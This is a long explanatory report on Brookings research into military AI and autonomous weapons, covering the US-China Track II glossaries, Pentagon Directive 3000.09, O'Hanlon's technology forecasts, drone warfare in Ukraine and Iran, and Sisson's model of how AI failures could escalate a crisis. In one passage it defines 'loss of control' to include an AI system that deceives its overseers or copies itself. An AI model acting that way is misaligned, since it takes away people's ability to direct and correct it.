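# Brookings Foreign Policy research on military AI and autonomous weapons

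## The scholars, their projects and the basic terms

The Brookings Institution is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., and its Foreign Policy program studies war, diplomacy and relations among the great powers. Several of the program's scholars write about how much artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics will change the way armies fight, whether the Pentagon adopts these technologies well, and how the United States and China, both nuclear powers, can keep a faulty or misread machine from starting a crisis between them.

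Part of this work belongs to a Brookings workstream called AI and National Security. The workstream aims to understand how AI changes security at home and abroad, including whether it strengthens or weakens authoritarian governments, and to draw up guidelines for responsible military use. Military use here includes logistics and command and control (the means by which commanders direct their forces) as well as lethal weapons.

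Brookings takes no position on military AI or autonomous weapons. Each publication gives only the views of its authors, according to the notice at the end of *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Scholars at Brookings may disagree with each other's forecasts.

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst and the program's director of research, mostly forecasts how far particular military technologies will change war. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow, studies how the failure or use of an AI-enabled military system could set off a confrontation between states. Colin Kahl came to the subject from government, where he was under secretary of defense for policy from 2021 to 2023. The under secretary is one of the officials who must approve most new autonomous weapons. Kahl has written about how hard it is to tell military AI from civilian AI.

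Brookings scholars were writing about military robots long before today's AI systems existed. P. W. Singer, then at Brookings, published *Wired for War* in 2009. The book covers the drones and bomb-disposal robots that US forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan, and what might happen as machines took over more of the fighting. John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded the international force in Afghanistan, was more concerned with the speed of combat. In a 2017 article with the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain, he used "hyperwar" to mean combat in which machines make almost all the decisions, too fast for people to take part in most of them. Allen became president of Brookings later that year.

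### The dialogue with Tsinghua University

In October 2019 Allen and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, opened a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Diplomats use "Track II" to mean regular unofficial talks between experts from two countries, some of them former officials. Brookings convenes the American team, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing convenes the Chinese one. Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles and the Minderoo Foundation in Australia, funded the talks, which took place in neutral countries. The teams met for the ninth time in Munich in February 2024. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from the Tsinghua centre, count 14 rounds by June 2026.

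The teams worked quietly, partly to give the two governments the confidence to talk to each other directly. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In May 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. It is hard to judge from outside how much the experts contributed to these steps, because the accounts of the Track II talks come from the people who run them. Brookings reports that the experts agreed on some broad principles, including that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

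Agreeing on a principle achieves little if the two sides define its terms differently. American and Chinese negotiators, for example, could agree to restrict "autonomous weapons" while having different weapons in mind. In a position paper for United Nations talks in 2018, China described the weapons at issue as lethal ones that, among other features, nobody can stop once they have started. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it.

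The teams chose to write separate glossaries and compare them. A shared glossary would have pushed them towards the vaguest wording that both could accept and hidden the differences that matter in a negotiation. At Munich they began with six entries, including lethality, human-machine interaction and the pair "autonomy and automation", and compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published. Brookings (2024) released the American glossary on 30 August 2024, added nine terms on 15 March 2025 and one more on 20 January 2026. The Tsinghua experts have published theirs in three parts.

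The American entries are based on government documents where possible, but they have no official standing, and US policy overrides them wherever the two differ. A few differ from how the same terms are used elsewhere. In writing on AI safety, "existential risk" usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The glossary's definition is much broader and includes an event that permanently harms a fifth of the world's population or one that makes half of global infrastructure temporarily unusable. Its definition of "loss of control" is closer to the usual one and covers any situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, including a system that deceives them or copies itself.

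### Autonomy and human control

The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The definition depends on what the person does. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande point out in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, that it doesn't depend on what the weapon is made of or how sophisticated its software is. A drone that relies heavily on machine learning is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks each target, while a much simpler device can be one.

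People who write about these weapons often describe the human role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

- **In the loop**, a person must approve each action. The crew of an American Reaper drone watch its video from a ground station and decide on every missile they launch.
- **On the loop**, a person can watch and stop the system. The Phalanx gun on many warships, in its automatic mode, detects an incoming missile and opens fire by itself, while a sailor can halt it.
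- **Out of the loop**, a person has no part once the system runs. Israel's Harpy, a small flying bomb, circles over an area, searches for the signals of enemy radars and dives into one that it finds.

By the Pentagon's definition the Phalanx and the Harpy are both autonomous weapons. The Reaper, flown in this way, is not.

The three examples simplify the boundary, because the Pentagon also recognizes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. A missile that a pilot fires at one particular aircraft is semi-autonomous even if nobody controls it after launch. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular column of tanks, but not simply any tank of a given model. Under that rule the Harpy is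 autonomous, since its operator chooses a type of target and a search area, and the machine chooses which radar to attack.

A person's position in the loop also reveals little about how good their control is. An operator who has two seconds to accept or reject a machine's recommendation, and no way of checking it, is formally in the loop. Critics of autonomous weapons therefore often ask for *meaningful* human control, in which a person has the information, time and power to change what the weapon does. That phrase has no agreed definition, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing paper for members of Congress, international bodies have none for "lethal autonomous weapon system" either. The Brookings glossary takes its definition of meaningful control from the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It requires operators to make informed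 and conscious decisions about using the weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the attack is lawful. Good design, testing and training must also make their control effective. The definition doesn't mention time, though an informed decision seems hard to make without it.

### What the Pentagon requires

American policy uses a different phrase, requiring that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force. The wording comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. The directive does not define "appropriate". It makes some weapons harder to approve than others, but it does not ban any particular weapon, as Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon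 office responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023).

An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews by senior officials, in addition to the ordinary process for buying arms. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request further input from the operator. The second review comes before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. It requires test results under realistic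 conditions, including an enemy who tries to fool the system, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages. If a later change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

The directive's exemptions from senior review are broad. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as the supervised weapons fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. A new Phalanx-type gun would normally be exempt, but a new Harpy would not, because it searches for targets without an operator supervising it. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the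 reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The directive also limits how cautious designers can be. It calls for them to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, by which it means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, which a weapon that never fires could not do.

Outsiders can hardly tell how strict the process is in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). By October 2023 the department would no longer discuss the matter. The lack of reviews up to 2019 has at least two possible explanations: the prospect of review may have discouraged developers from proposing such weapons, or the exemptions may have covered everything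 they wanted to build.

Officials do not always describe the policy accurately. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this. It defines weapons that attack without further human action and sets out how to get them approved. An earlier CSIS article, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, had already pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy.

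The January 2023 text of the directive is the last known version, though a newer one may exist. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum gives few clues about how the directive will change. It criticizes earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop.

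Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the department would move too fast and take people out of decisions to kill. Horowitz was less worried about the revision, because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably, but he thought Congress should write the human role into law. The Senate's mid-2026 draft of the annual defence bill would partly do this. It would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive that neither text defines.

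Bondar and Mande want the update to address a different gap. They argue that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the thing that flies and explodes, even though the decision to strike increasingly comes from software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them. They would classify such software as an autonomous weapon itself once it can select and attack targets without an operator. Their proposal would exclude much of the targeting software now in use, because a person still approves the strike. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model, helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. If officers approved each of those targets, the attacks involved no autonomous weapon under either definition, even if the officers had little time to review each target.

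## How far AI and robots will change war, and how well the Pentagon adapts

Analysts in Washington have announced military revolutions before, and software that helps plan a thousand strikes in a day may look like another. In the 1990s, many analysts believed that fast computers were about to transform every part of warfare, which they called the "revolution in military affairs". Some wanted the Pentagon to shrink its combat forces and overseas presence to pay for research and new kinds of unit. O'Hanlon doubted that a revolution was coming, and he still uses the method he devised to test the claim.

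### Forecasting one technology at a time

The enthusiasts often cited Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, and argued that other military technologies were starting to advance at a similar pace. To check this claim, O'Hanlon divided military technology into 29 categories, from chemical sensors to armour, in his book *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000), and asked how far each would advance by 2020. Twenty years was a suitable period because large weapons take about that long to develop, so laboratories were already working on much of what armies would have in 2020.

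He started from the limits set by physics. Water absorbs almost all light and radio waves within 100 to 200 metres, and sonar was already a mature technology, which counts against enthusiasts' prediction that new sensors would make the oceans "transparent". The curve of the Earth also limits radar. By a rule of thumb in O'Hanlon's *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, a radar's horizon in miles is about 90 times the square root of its altitude in miles. The 90 is roughly the square root of the Earth's diameter, 8,000 miles. An aircraft nine miles up can therefore detect a ship up to about 270 miles away, and a more powerful radar would not extend that range much.

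Next O'Hanlon read the scientific and defence literature to learn what researchers were developing. He made a first estimate for each category, then took his estimates to experts, including some at the national weapons laboratories. He gave each category one of three ratings. "Moderate" means performance improves by a few per cent, or a couple of tens of per cent at most. "High" means an improvement of perhaps 50 to 100 per cent. "Revolutionary" means forces can do important things on the battlefield that they could not attempt before. He calls these terms "subjective and somewhat imprecise".

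This method makes it hard to build a case on the few most exciting technologies, but its weakness is that technologies combine. O'Hanlon conceded that a few radical advances might have revolutionary effects by linking older weapons together, and this weakness caused one of his own errors.

O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, marked his own forecast two years before it fell due.

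| Rating | Forecast in 2000 | His scoring in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 (computer hardware and software) | 3 (the same two and robotics) |
| High | 8 | 2 (missiles; radar and radio sensors) |
| Moderate | 19 | 24 |

He considers the forecast broadly right, since most military technology did advance slowly. But by his own account all eight "high" ratings were wrong, because robotics advanced faster than he expected and the other seven technologies more slowly. He left 19 of the 29 ratings unchanged, whereas a forecast of "moderate" for everything would have matched 24 of his final ratings. That forecast would have missed computers, though, which arguably mattered more than most of the other categories combined.

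O'Hanlon thinks he underrated robotics because he looked at each technology by itself. Small, cheap processors improved almost every kind of drone, and after the attacks of September 2001 American forces had urgent uses for them. By 2018 the Pentagon owned about 20,000 unmanned vehicles. He also said too little about cyber vulnerability. He expected much better computers, but he did not foresee how much armies would depend on systems an enemy could hack. He suspects this dependence was the most consequential change of the period.

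The new rating for robotics depends on what "revolutionary" means. Elsewhere O'Hanlon defines revolutionary change as progress that makes old weapons and tactics obsolete and new ones possible. By 2018 drones had made new tactics possible but had made little obsolete, since, as he observes, they filled important niches and mostly did not displace older systems.

### AI and robotics to 2040

For 2020 to 2040, O'Hanlon kept the 29 categories and added ten, including AI and big data, quantum computing, and satellites. Some of the additions address his earlier mistakes. Offensive cyber operations now have their own category, and a new category for networks of devices covers some of the ways technologies combine.

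O'Hanlon expects war to change more in this period than in the previous two decades. He thinks computers and robotics will keep advancing fast and that there will be breakthroughs in AI as well. He says these changes "may or may not" add up to a revolution, a forecast that is hard to prove wrong. In *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, O'Hanlon (2022) argues that if a revolution comes by 2040, digital technology will drive it, because vehicles, ships and aircraft are changing much more slowly.

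He is optimistic about AI because armies have not yet learned to use most of the computing power available to them. AI could automatically combine data from many satellites and other sensors, so that a force would depend less on a few large satellites that an enemy could shoot down. Pentagon spending on AI, big data, quantum computing and related work had also risen, from $5.6 billion in 2012 to $7.4 billion in 2017. His main example of AI in 2018 was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained computers to recognize things in images. That technology is narrower than a general-purpose model such as Claude, which reportedly helped orchestrate the opening strikes on Iran, so his forecast for AI may prove too cautious.

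The argument about robotics is mostly about price. In 2018 a small quadcopter (a helicopter drone with four rotors) with a range of about a kilometre cost hundreds of dollars, and a drone that could fly for ten hours cost hundreds of thousands. At such prices an army can buy enough drones to form a swarm, in which many robotic devices coordinate an attack or defence. A swarm could share information about the enemy and strike where defences are weakest, the kind of combat that Allen and Husain call hyperwar. Some drones would probably survive any defence that didn't clear the whole area. Swarms could also be used for protection, for instance to shield Seoul from North Korean artillery.

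O'Hanlon expects that robots will sometimes decide when to use force, because waiting for a person will take too long, and he doubts that treaties could prevent this. He is more cautious about predicting when a machine might choose which people to kill. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the United States could be about a decade from being able to build such a robot, though he said it had no plans to. In 2022 O'Hanlon judged that this ability was "likely still close to a decade away".

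### The approach to Riga

O'Hanlon's Brookings essay *The role of AI in future warfare*, based on his book *The Senkaku Paradox* (2019), estimates what a swarm might cost and achieve. In its scenario, set some time before 2040, Russian soldiers seize a farming village in eastern Latvia or Estonia, supposedly to protect Russian speakers. Both countries belong to NATO, which wants to send heavy forces to Baltic ports. Russia releases underwater drones from Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic coast. They travel to the approaches to Riga, the Latvian capital, and wait there as mobile mines.

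The water that ships must cross near Riga is about 40 miles wide. A modern torpedo such as the American Mark 48 can lock on to a ship from 4,000 yards, or 2.3 miles. A drone with a similar weapon would cover a strip about 4.5 miles wide, so nine in a row could cover the approach. O'Hanlon places the drones only a mile apart, 40 to a line, so that several can fire at the same ship. He proposes multiplying the number by two to four to allow for breakdowns and for drones that NATO destroys. With several lines, he arrives at 200 to 500 drones. He doesn't say how many lines, but three with this allowance would require 240 to 480 drones.

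O'Hanlon estimates the total cost at no more than several hundred million dollars, which even Russia's relatively modest military budget could cover. If that means $300 million to $500 million, each drone would cost between $600,000 and $2.5 million. Two of his examples suggest that the vessel itself could be cheap. Around 2009, drug smugglers could spend under $1 million to build a low-lying boat that carried ten tons of cargo, and an ocean glider that crossed the Atlantic cost $100,000. But neither price includes a torpedo, or the sensors and software to tell a troop transport from a ferry. At five times his estimate, the barrier would cost roughly $2 billion, a considerable sum for closing one port.

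The drones are less certain to escape detection by NATO than the essay suggests. O'Hanlon puts them in water at least 100 feet deep, where they would be hard to see. But that is only about 30 metres, and in his own forecast he mentions the growing use of lasers to hunt submarines in fairly shallow water. Sonar is a smaller threat, because many active sonars, which send out a sound and detect its echo, still have a range of less than ten kilometres.

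O'Hanlon's allowance for losses assumes that between a quarter and a half of the drones survive. The close spacing adds a further margin, because a line that lost three quarters of its drones evenly would still have one every four miles, enough to cover the approach. But NATO would not destroy them evenly, since minesweepers usually clear a narrow channel, where they might remove every drone. The others would then have to move in and close the gap. O'Hanlon thinks they could coordinate this by communicating or, if NATO jammed their signals, change position on a schedule without knowing where the gaps were. In 2013 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, rated the maturity of such networks between 1 and 3 on a scale that runs to 9.

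The Iran war shows that drone losses can be much heavier than he allows. According to JINSA's *What the Iran War Shows About the Future of Warfighting*, a commentary from an American advocacy group, US and partner defences intercepted over 6,000 Iranian drones, while dozens and perhaps hundreds hit infrastructure in Arab states. If NATO destroyed nine in ten of the drones off Riga, Russia would need 1,200 to keep three full lines. The comparison is rough because drones are far easier to find in the air than under water.

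NATO could also bomb the drones before Russia released them, or send its own swarm to hunt them. Or it could avoid the Baltic by landing in Germany, the Netherlands or France and moving east by road and rail. O'Hanlon accepts that these measures might work and still expects NATO to win a conventional war there, but he worries about how long they would take. He cites an estimate by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge that clearing Iranian mines from the Persian Gulf would take a month or more. If Moscow expected a similar delay, it might doubt that NATO would respond at all, so the barrier could weaken deterrence even if NATO could break through it. The estimate of the barrier's price is fairly well supported, but its ability to cause a long delay depends on technology that nobody had built when O'Hanlon wrote.

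### What Ukraine and Iran have changed

The Riga barrier relies on Russia knowing where the ships must go. O'Hanlon reads the war in Ukraine in a similar way. *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026) summarizes a podcast interview on 26 August 2026 in which he discussed the war's lessons. Robbin Laird, a defence analyst, uses the interview to support his own theory of how to organise armed forces, so some of the emphasis may be Laird's.

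According to Laird, O'Hanlon believes that drones have "revolutionized the close fight" in Ukraine. Mass-produced drones have taken over the work of artillery along a front of about 600 miles, and anything larger than a soldier on foot is hard to move without being seen and destroyed. O'Hanlon attributes this as much to the front as to the drones, because the lines have stayed in place for years and both sides have had time to fill the air above them. An attacker who can choose between many routes poses a different problem, because the defender cannot keep tens of thousands of drones ready on each one.

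The lessons of Ukraine apply to some wars better than others. O'Hanlon thinks Korea would be the closest match, since both sides have fortified a fixed border for decades. He expects more movement in a land war in the Baltic region, with heavy jamming by both sides. For a war over Taiwan, he recommends that American forces jam the signals from Chinese satellites, use decoys, keep ships beyond the range of short-range drones and rely on submarines, which remain very hard to find.

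Others think the change is much wider. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, see the Iran war as clear evidence of an "era of precise mass", in which armies use large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons. Horowitz is the former official who oversaw the revision of the Pentagon's autonomy directive, and Lauren Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University. Talmadge and Karlin (2026), in *The end of the American way of war?*, published by Brookings, argue that American bases and surface ships close to an enemy are no longer safe from attack. They treat the war as a preview of what Russia and China could do with their far better arsenals. They want the United States to spread out and harden its bases, rebuild its munitions stocks, and buy more attack submarines and unmanned systems cheap enough to lose.

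These views conflict with O'Hanlon's less than they seem to. An air base is fixed in place, like a trench line in Ukraine, so his reasoning implies that drones can threaten it. His Riga essay already warned that swarms of quadcopters, each carrying a few kilograms of explosive, could destroy jets on NATO airfields. American strategy depends on many such fixed sites, including ports and supply depots, so a change that threatened all of them would be hard to describe as niche.

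The main disagreement is over armies on the move. O'Hanlon still supports upgrading the M1 tank, for example, and building a new tiltrotor aircraft to carry troops, though he would leave reconnaissance to drones. A fast-moving war between two armies with plenty of drones would test his view far better than a static front or an exchange of air strikes.

### Whether the Pentagon can adapt

O'Hanlon argues that a military revolution requires more than new technology. Armed forces must also find new ways to organise and fight with it, as they did in the 1930s and 1940s with the aircraft carrier and the blitzkrieg. He considers this the hardest part to forecast because it depends on bureaucracies, politics and the wars a country happens to be fighting.

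O'Hanlon describes one recent American success and one failure. After 2001 the armed forces quickly found new uses for drones, especially in hunting al-Qaida, because commanders could see that drones saved lives and helped missions succeed. Over the same years the Pentagon filled its weapons with computers but neglected their security. By 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, could vouch for the cyber systems of almost no major American weapon. A retired Army logistician told O'Hanlon that the service had often lost track of supplies in the 1991 Gulf War and did much better in Iraq in 2003, but that a cyberattack might return it to "the dark ages".

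The contrast suggests that the Pentagon adapts well when a war makes the need obvious and poorly when the danger is hypothetical. An Army decision in August 2026 does not fit this pattern well. ABC News' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe focused on learning drone warfare* (2026) reports that 600 soldiers of the 173rd Airborne Brigade, which is based in Italy and Germany, had formed a specialist drone battalion the previous November to learn from forces such as Ukraine's and report back to the Army. Since then, Iranian drones had killed American troops, and defending against them had used up scarce interceptor missiles. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, nevertheless ordered the battalion to become ordinary airborne infantry again. *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the change would follow Saber Junction, an exercise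 in August and September.

The Army said the battalion would first hand over what it had learned. One official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the plan had always been to reconsider the unit's future after the summer exercises. But the same official said most people had expected its drone work to continue under General Randy George, whom Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed in April and LaNeve replaced. CBS News' *U.S. Army moves to end drone battalion set up to absorb lessons* (2026) cites current and former officials who describe tension between LaNeve and the senior officers behind the battalion, including George.

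O'Hanlon has criticized the decision. According to Laird's summary, he doesn't claim to know LaNeve's reasons, but he sees a familiar temptation for new leaders to undo a predecessor's favourite project because it was not theirs. He also worries that "vendettas" among the Pentagon's civilian leaders are spreading to the uniformed ranks. One battalion is weak evidence about a whole army, and the unit's findings may outlast it, but experience is harder to pass on in a report. A Ukrainian drone specialist told the security news site The Cipher Brief that only Iran, Russia and Ukraine can fight efficiently with drones, and that Americans had helped to produce interceptors without learning to use them in battle. He recommended constant, rapid feedback between soldiers and manufacturers, which a permanent drone unit could presumably provide.

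Adaptation also depends on how the Pentagon gets its money. O'Hanlon wants much more capacity to expand weapons production quickly, because he thinks American war games concentrate on the first days or weeks of a conflict that could last years. He objects to budgets that give the department large sums for vaguely defined purposes, but he would let Congress relax its detailed oversight of munitions and drones, which change too fast for the usual process. He would keep full congressional control over slow, consequential programmes such as Golden Dome, the planned national missile defence system.

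The compromise is sensible for speed, since a drone design can be out of date before a normal budget cycle ends. But O'Hanlon himself complains that the Pentagon carelessly built weaknesses into its weapons when computers were also changing fast. Drones depend on software and radio links that an enemy will try to hack or jam. With less scrutiny from Congress, the Pentagon could easily repeat that mistake.

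## How military AI could start or widen a crisis between the United States and China

A software fault in a military drone or network becomes an international problem when it damages the property of another country, whose leaders may have no way of knowing the damage was unintended. Brookings scholars worry about this most between the United States and China, because both are quickly adding AI to their armed forces and neither knows much about the other's systems.

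### The competition in military AI

American officials often call the competition over AI a race. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, and R. David Edelman, the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, think the word oversimplifies it. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan argues that American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, systems that can do almost any mental task a person can, while China mostly wants to spread AI through its factories, hospitals and public services. Kahl also calls the idea of a contest with a single finish line misleading in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article reposted on the website QOSHE.

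Armed forces measure themselves against each other, though, so the military competition looks more like a race. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian (2026) of Peking University calls it "a classic zero-sum dynamic" in which neither side will make concessions on its own initiative. The U.S. AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

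O'Hanlon expects AI to matter in military intelligence, battle management and the coordination of swarms by about 2030. His essay in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, Okinawa or Guam with hundreds or thousands of missiles and drones. People probably couldn't assign interceptors to so many targets in time. They also couldn't check most of the AI's choices.

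In 2020 outsiders knew little about how far China had got with AI weapons. In the Brookings paper *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Elsa Kania (2020) found no direct evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had formally fielded an "AI weapon", which the PLA's own dictionary defined in 2011 as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. She also found no clear sign that the PLA was keener than other militaries to take people out of decisions. She was more worried about accidents, because the PLA might field unsafe or unreliable systems. It had no recent experience of war, was trying to catch up with a stronger rival, and had published nothing about how it tested such systems.

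Researchers now know more about what the PLA wants from AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control over 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political events from news and social media, or to defend networks automatically. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that China also featured uncrewed vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft prominently in its September 2025 military parade. But requests for bids and parades don't show that a system works or that troops use it.

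The PLA is especially interested in software that advises commanders, partly because it doubts its own officers' judgment. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on such software could increase the risk of miscalculation. It could also make signaling harder. If American leaders move a ship as a mild warning, they need to know how Chinese software will classify the movement as well as how a Chinese general will interpret it.

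### Sisson's four phases

Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, set out a general model of how such a confrontation unfolds. Brookings and Tsinghua published it in November 2025 with replies from Kahl and two Chinese members of the dialogue. She defines an AI-powered military crisis as an interaction between states that has four phases:

- **Initiation** is the source of the crisis, either a technical failure or a government's use of an AI-enabled system in a provocative or dangerous way.
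- **Action** is what the system then does.
- **Effect** is the harm, which may fall on civilians, infrastructure, military forces or the natural environment.
- **Response** is what the harmed state does about it. It may repair the damage, engage the military it holds responsible, or retaliate.

Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure: an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, an error they cannot identify because the model is too opaque or is itself malicious, and a signal distorted by a natural event such as a solar storm. Her four kinds of government use are intentional disruption, intentional destruction, and the accidental or unauthorized version of each. Disruption includes corrupting a system's data or flooding the system with traffic, and destruction can be carried out physically or by cyberattack.

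If the harmed state responds with its own AI-enabled systems, those can also fail or provoke the other state, and the response then becomes the initiation phase of another round.

The harmed state sees the action and its effect, but it has to guess what initiated the action. A drone that crosses a border because of a faulty sensor looks the same on radar as one that crosses on orders. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, warns in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues that governments may increasingly read system failures as hostile intent.

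All four government uses on Sisson's list involve disrupting or destroying something, so it is unclear where to put a surveillance drone that alarms the other side just by flying close to a missile base.

### A cyber exchange in four phases

A hypothetical case shows how the loop could work. The US Navy is holding an exercise near Taiwan when an AI system that defends a logistics network on Guam detects unusual traffic and traces it to a server in southern China. The system prepares to cut the server off, following rules that its operators approved months earlier.

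The *initiation* is a mistake because the AI system has not recognized that criminals have taken over the server, which also carries data from Chinese coastal radars. The case fits two of Sisson's categories because it involves both an identifiable error and an accidental disruption.

The *action* is a flood of data that overwhelms the server. The *effect* is that screens at a Chinese air-defence command go blank for ten minutes. Nobody dies, and nothing is permanently damaged.

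The Chinese officers know that American warships are nearby and that an attacker would probably start by blinding China's radars. So they conclude that an attack may have begun, and order their own cyber system to disable a satellite link that the ships use.

That order starts the second round, in which the disruption is intentional. The American commanders lose their link and correctly conclude that China attacked it on purpose, but they may not know that their own software acted first.

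Parts of this case resemble systems that militaries want. One PLA request was for an "active" cyber defence platform that would hunt for intruders, lure them into traps and trace them to their origin. It would also suggest defensive plans to its operators, so a person might still approve each step.

Edelman gives a reason to doubt that such exchanges would run at machine speed. He recalls on the Brookings podcast that about 15 years ago, officials feared cyberattacks would force them to make every decision "at network speed". Instead, the United States has mostly been able to respond when and how it chooses, often without using cyber weapons. He still thinks AI will put more pressure on decisions than cyberattacks did. His example is a downed plane or a rogue anti-aircraft system with some AI in it, where neither government can explain what happened and there is little time to talk.

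Slower decisions would help in the Guam case only if the officers used the time to find out what had happened. People ordered the Chinese response because they had misunderstood the cause. Edelman also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's conclusion over one's own. If an AI system had indicated that an attack was under way, the officers might have been even less likely to wait.

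### Deciding what to govern first

Washington and Beijing can't negotiate about every AI system at once, so Sisson wants them to agree first on a method for setting priorities. She describes three methods. Governments could rank systems by risk, which is the probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system leads to a crisis. Or they could rank systems by technical maturity, dealing first with those closest to military use.

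The methods can easily disagree. The figures below are invented, with seriousness on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

| System | Probability of a crisis within ten years | Seriousness | Risk | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated network defence | 20% | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Swarm of patrol drones | 10% | 30 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| AI that interprets nuclear warning data | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

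Nuclear warning comes first by risk, the swarm by number of scenarios, and network defence by maturity.

Sisson admits a flaw in each method. There is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any AI-powered crisis, or even of a broad category of them. In the table, lowering the probability for nuclear warning from 0.5% to 0.1% would reduce its risk score to 1 and move it from first place to last. Negotiators could not determine from existing data which figure was right.

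Any count of scenarios is incomplete because some are impossible to foresee, and the total depends on how finely analysts divide them. A collision between two drones could count as one scenario or as a separate one for each sea where it could happen. Judging maturity requires forecasts of technical progress, which governments would have to keep updating. If engineers finished the nuclear warning system in one year instead of five, it would rank above the swarm.

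Governments could also combine criteria, for instance by multiplying the number of scenarios by their seriousness. Nuclear warning would then score 3,000, the swarm 600 and network defence 120, the same ranking as for risk. This method still relies on a guess about probability, because it treats every scenario as equally likely.

Sisson sees no basis for expecting one method to prevent crises better than another. She thinks governments should start talking anyway.

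### Missing data and missing trust

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, agrees that probability cannot yet be calculated, because there is too little data on how AI fails in real military use. He proposes a hybrid approach in which governments give priority to mature systems and monitor emerging ones in case they advance suddenly. In the invented example, negotiators would start with network defence and the swarm, and monitor nuclear warning.

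Sun also wants strict human control of nuclear command and control, with a person in or on the loop. Without that requirement, his ordering would be strange, since nuclear warning could do by far the most harm. He also suggests that militaries log their AI errors, including decisions that differ sharply from what they expected. Over time, these logs might supply some of the missing data, although each military would have good reasons to keep its logs secret.

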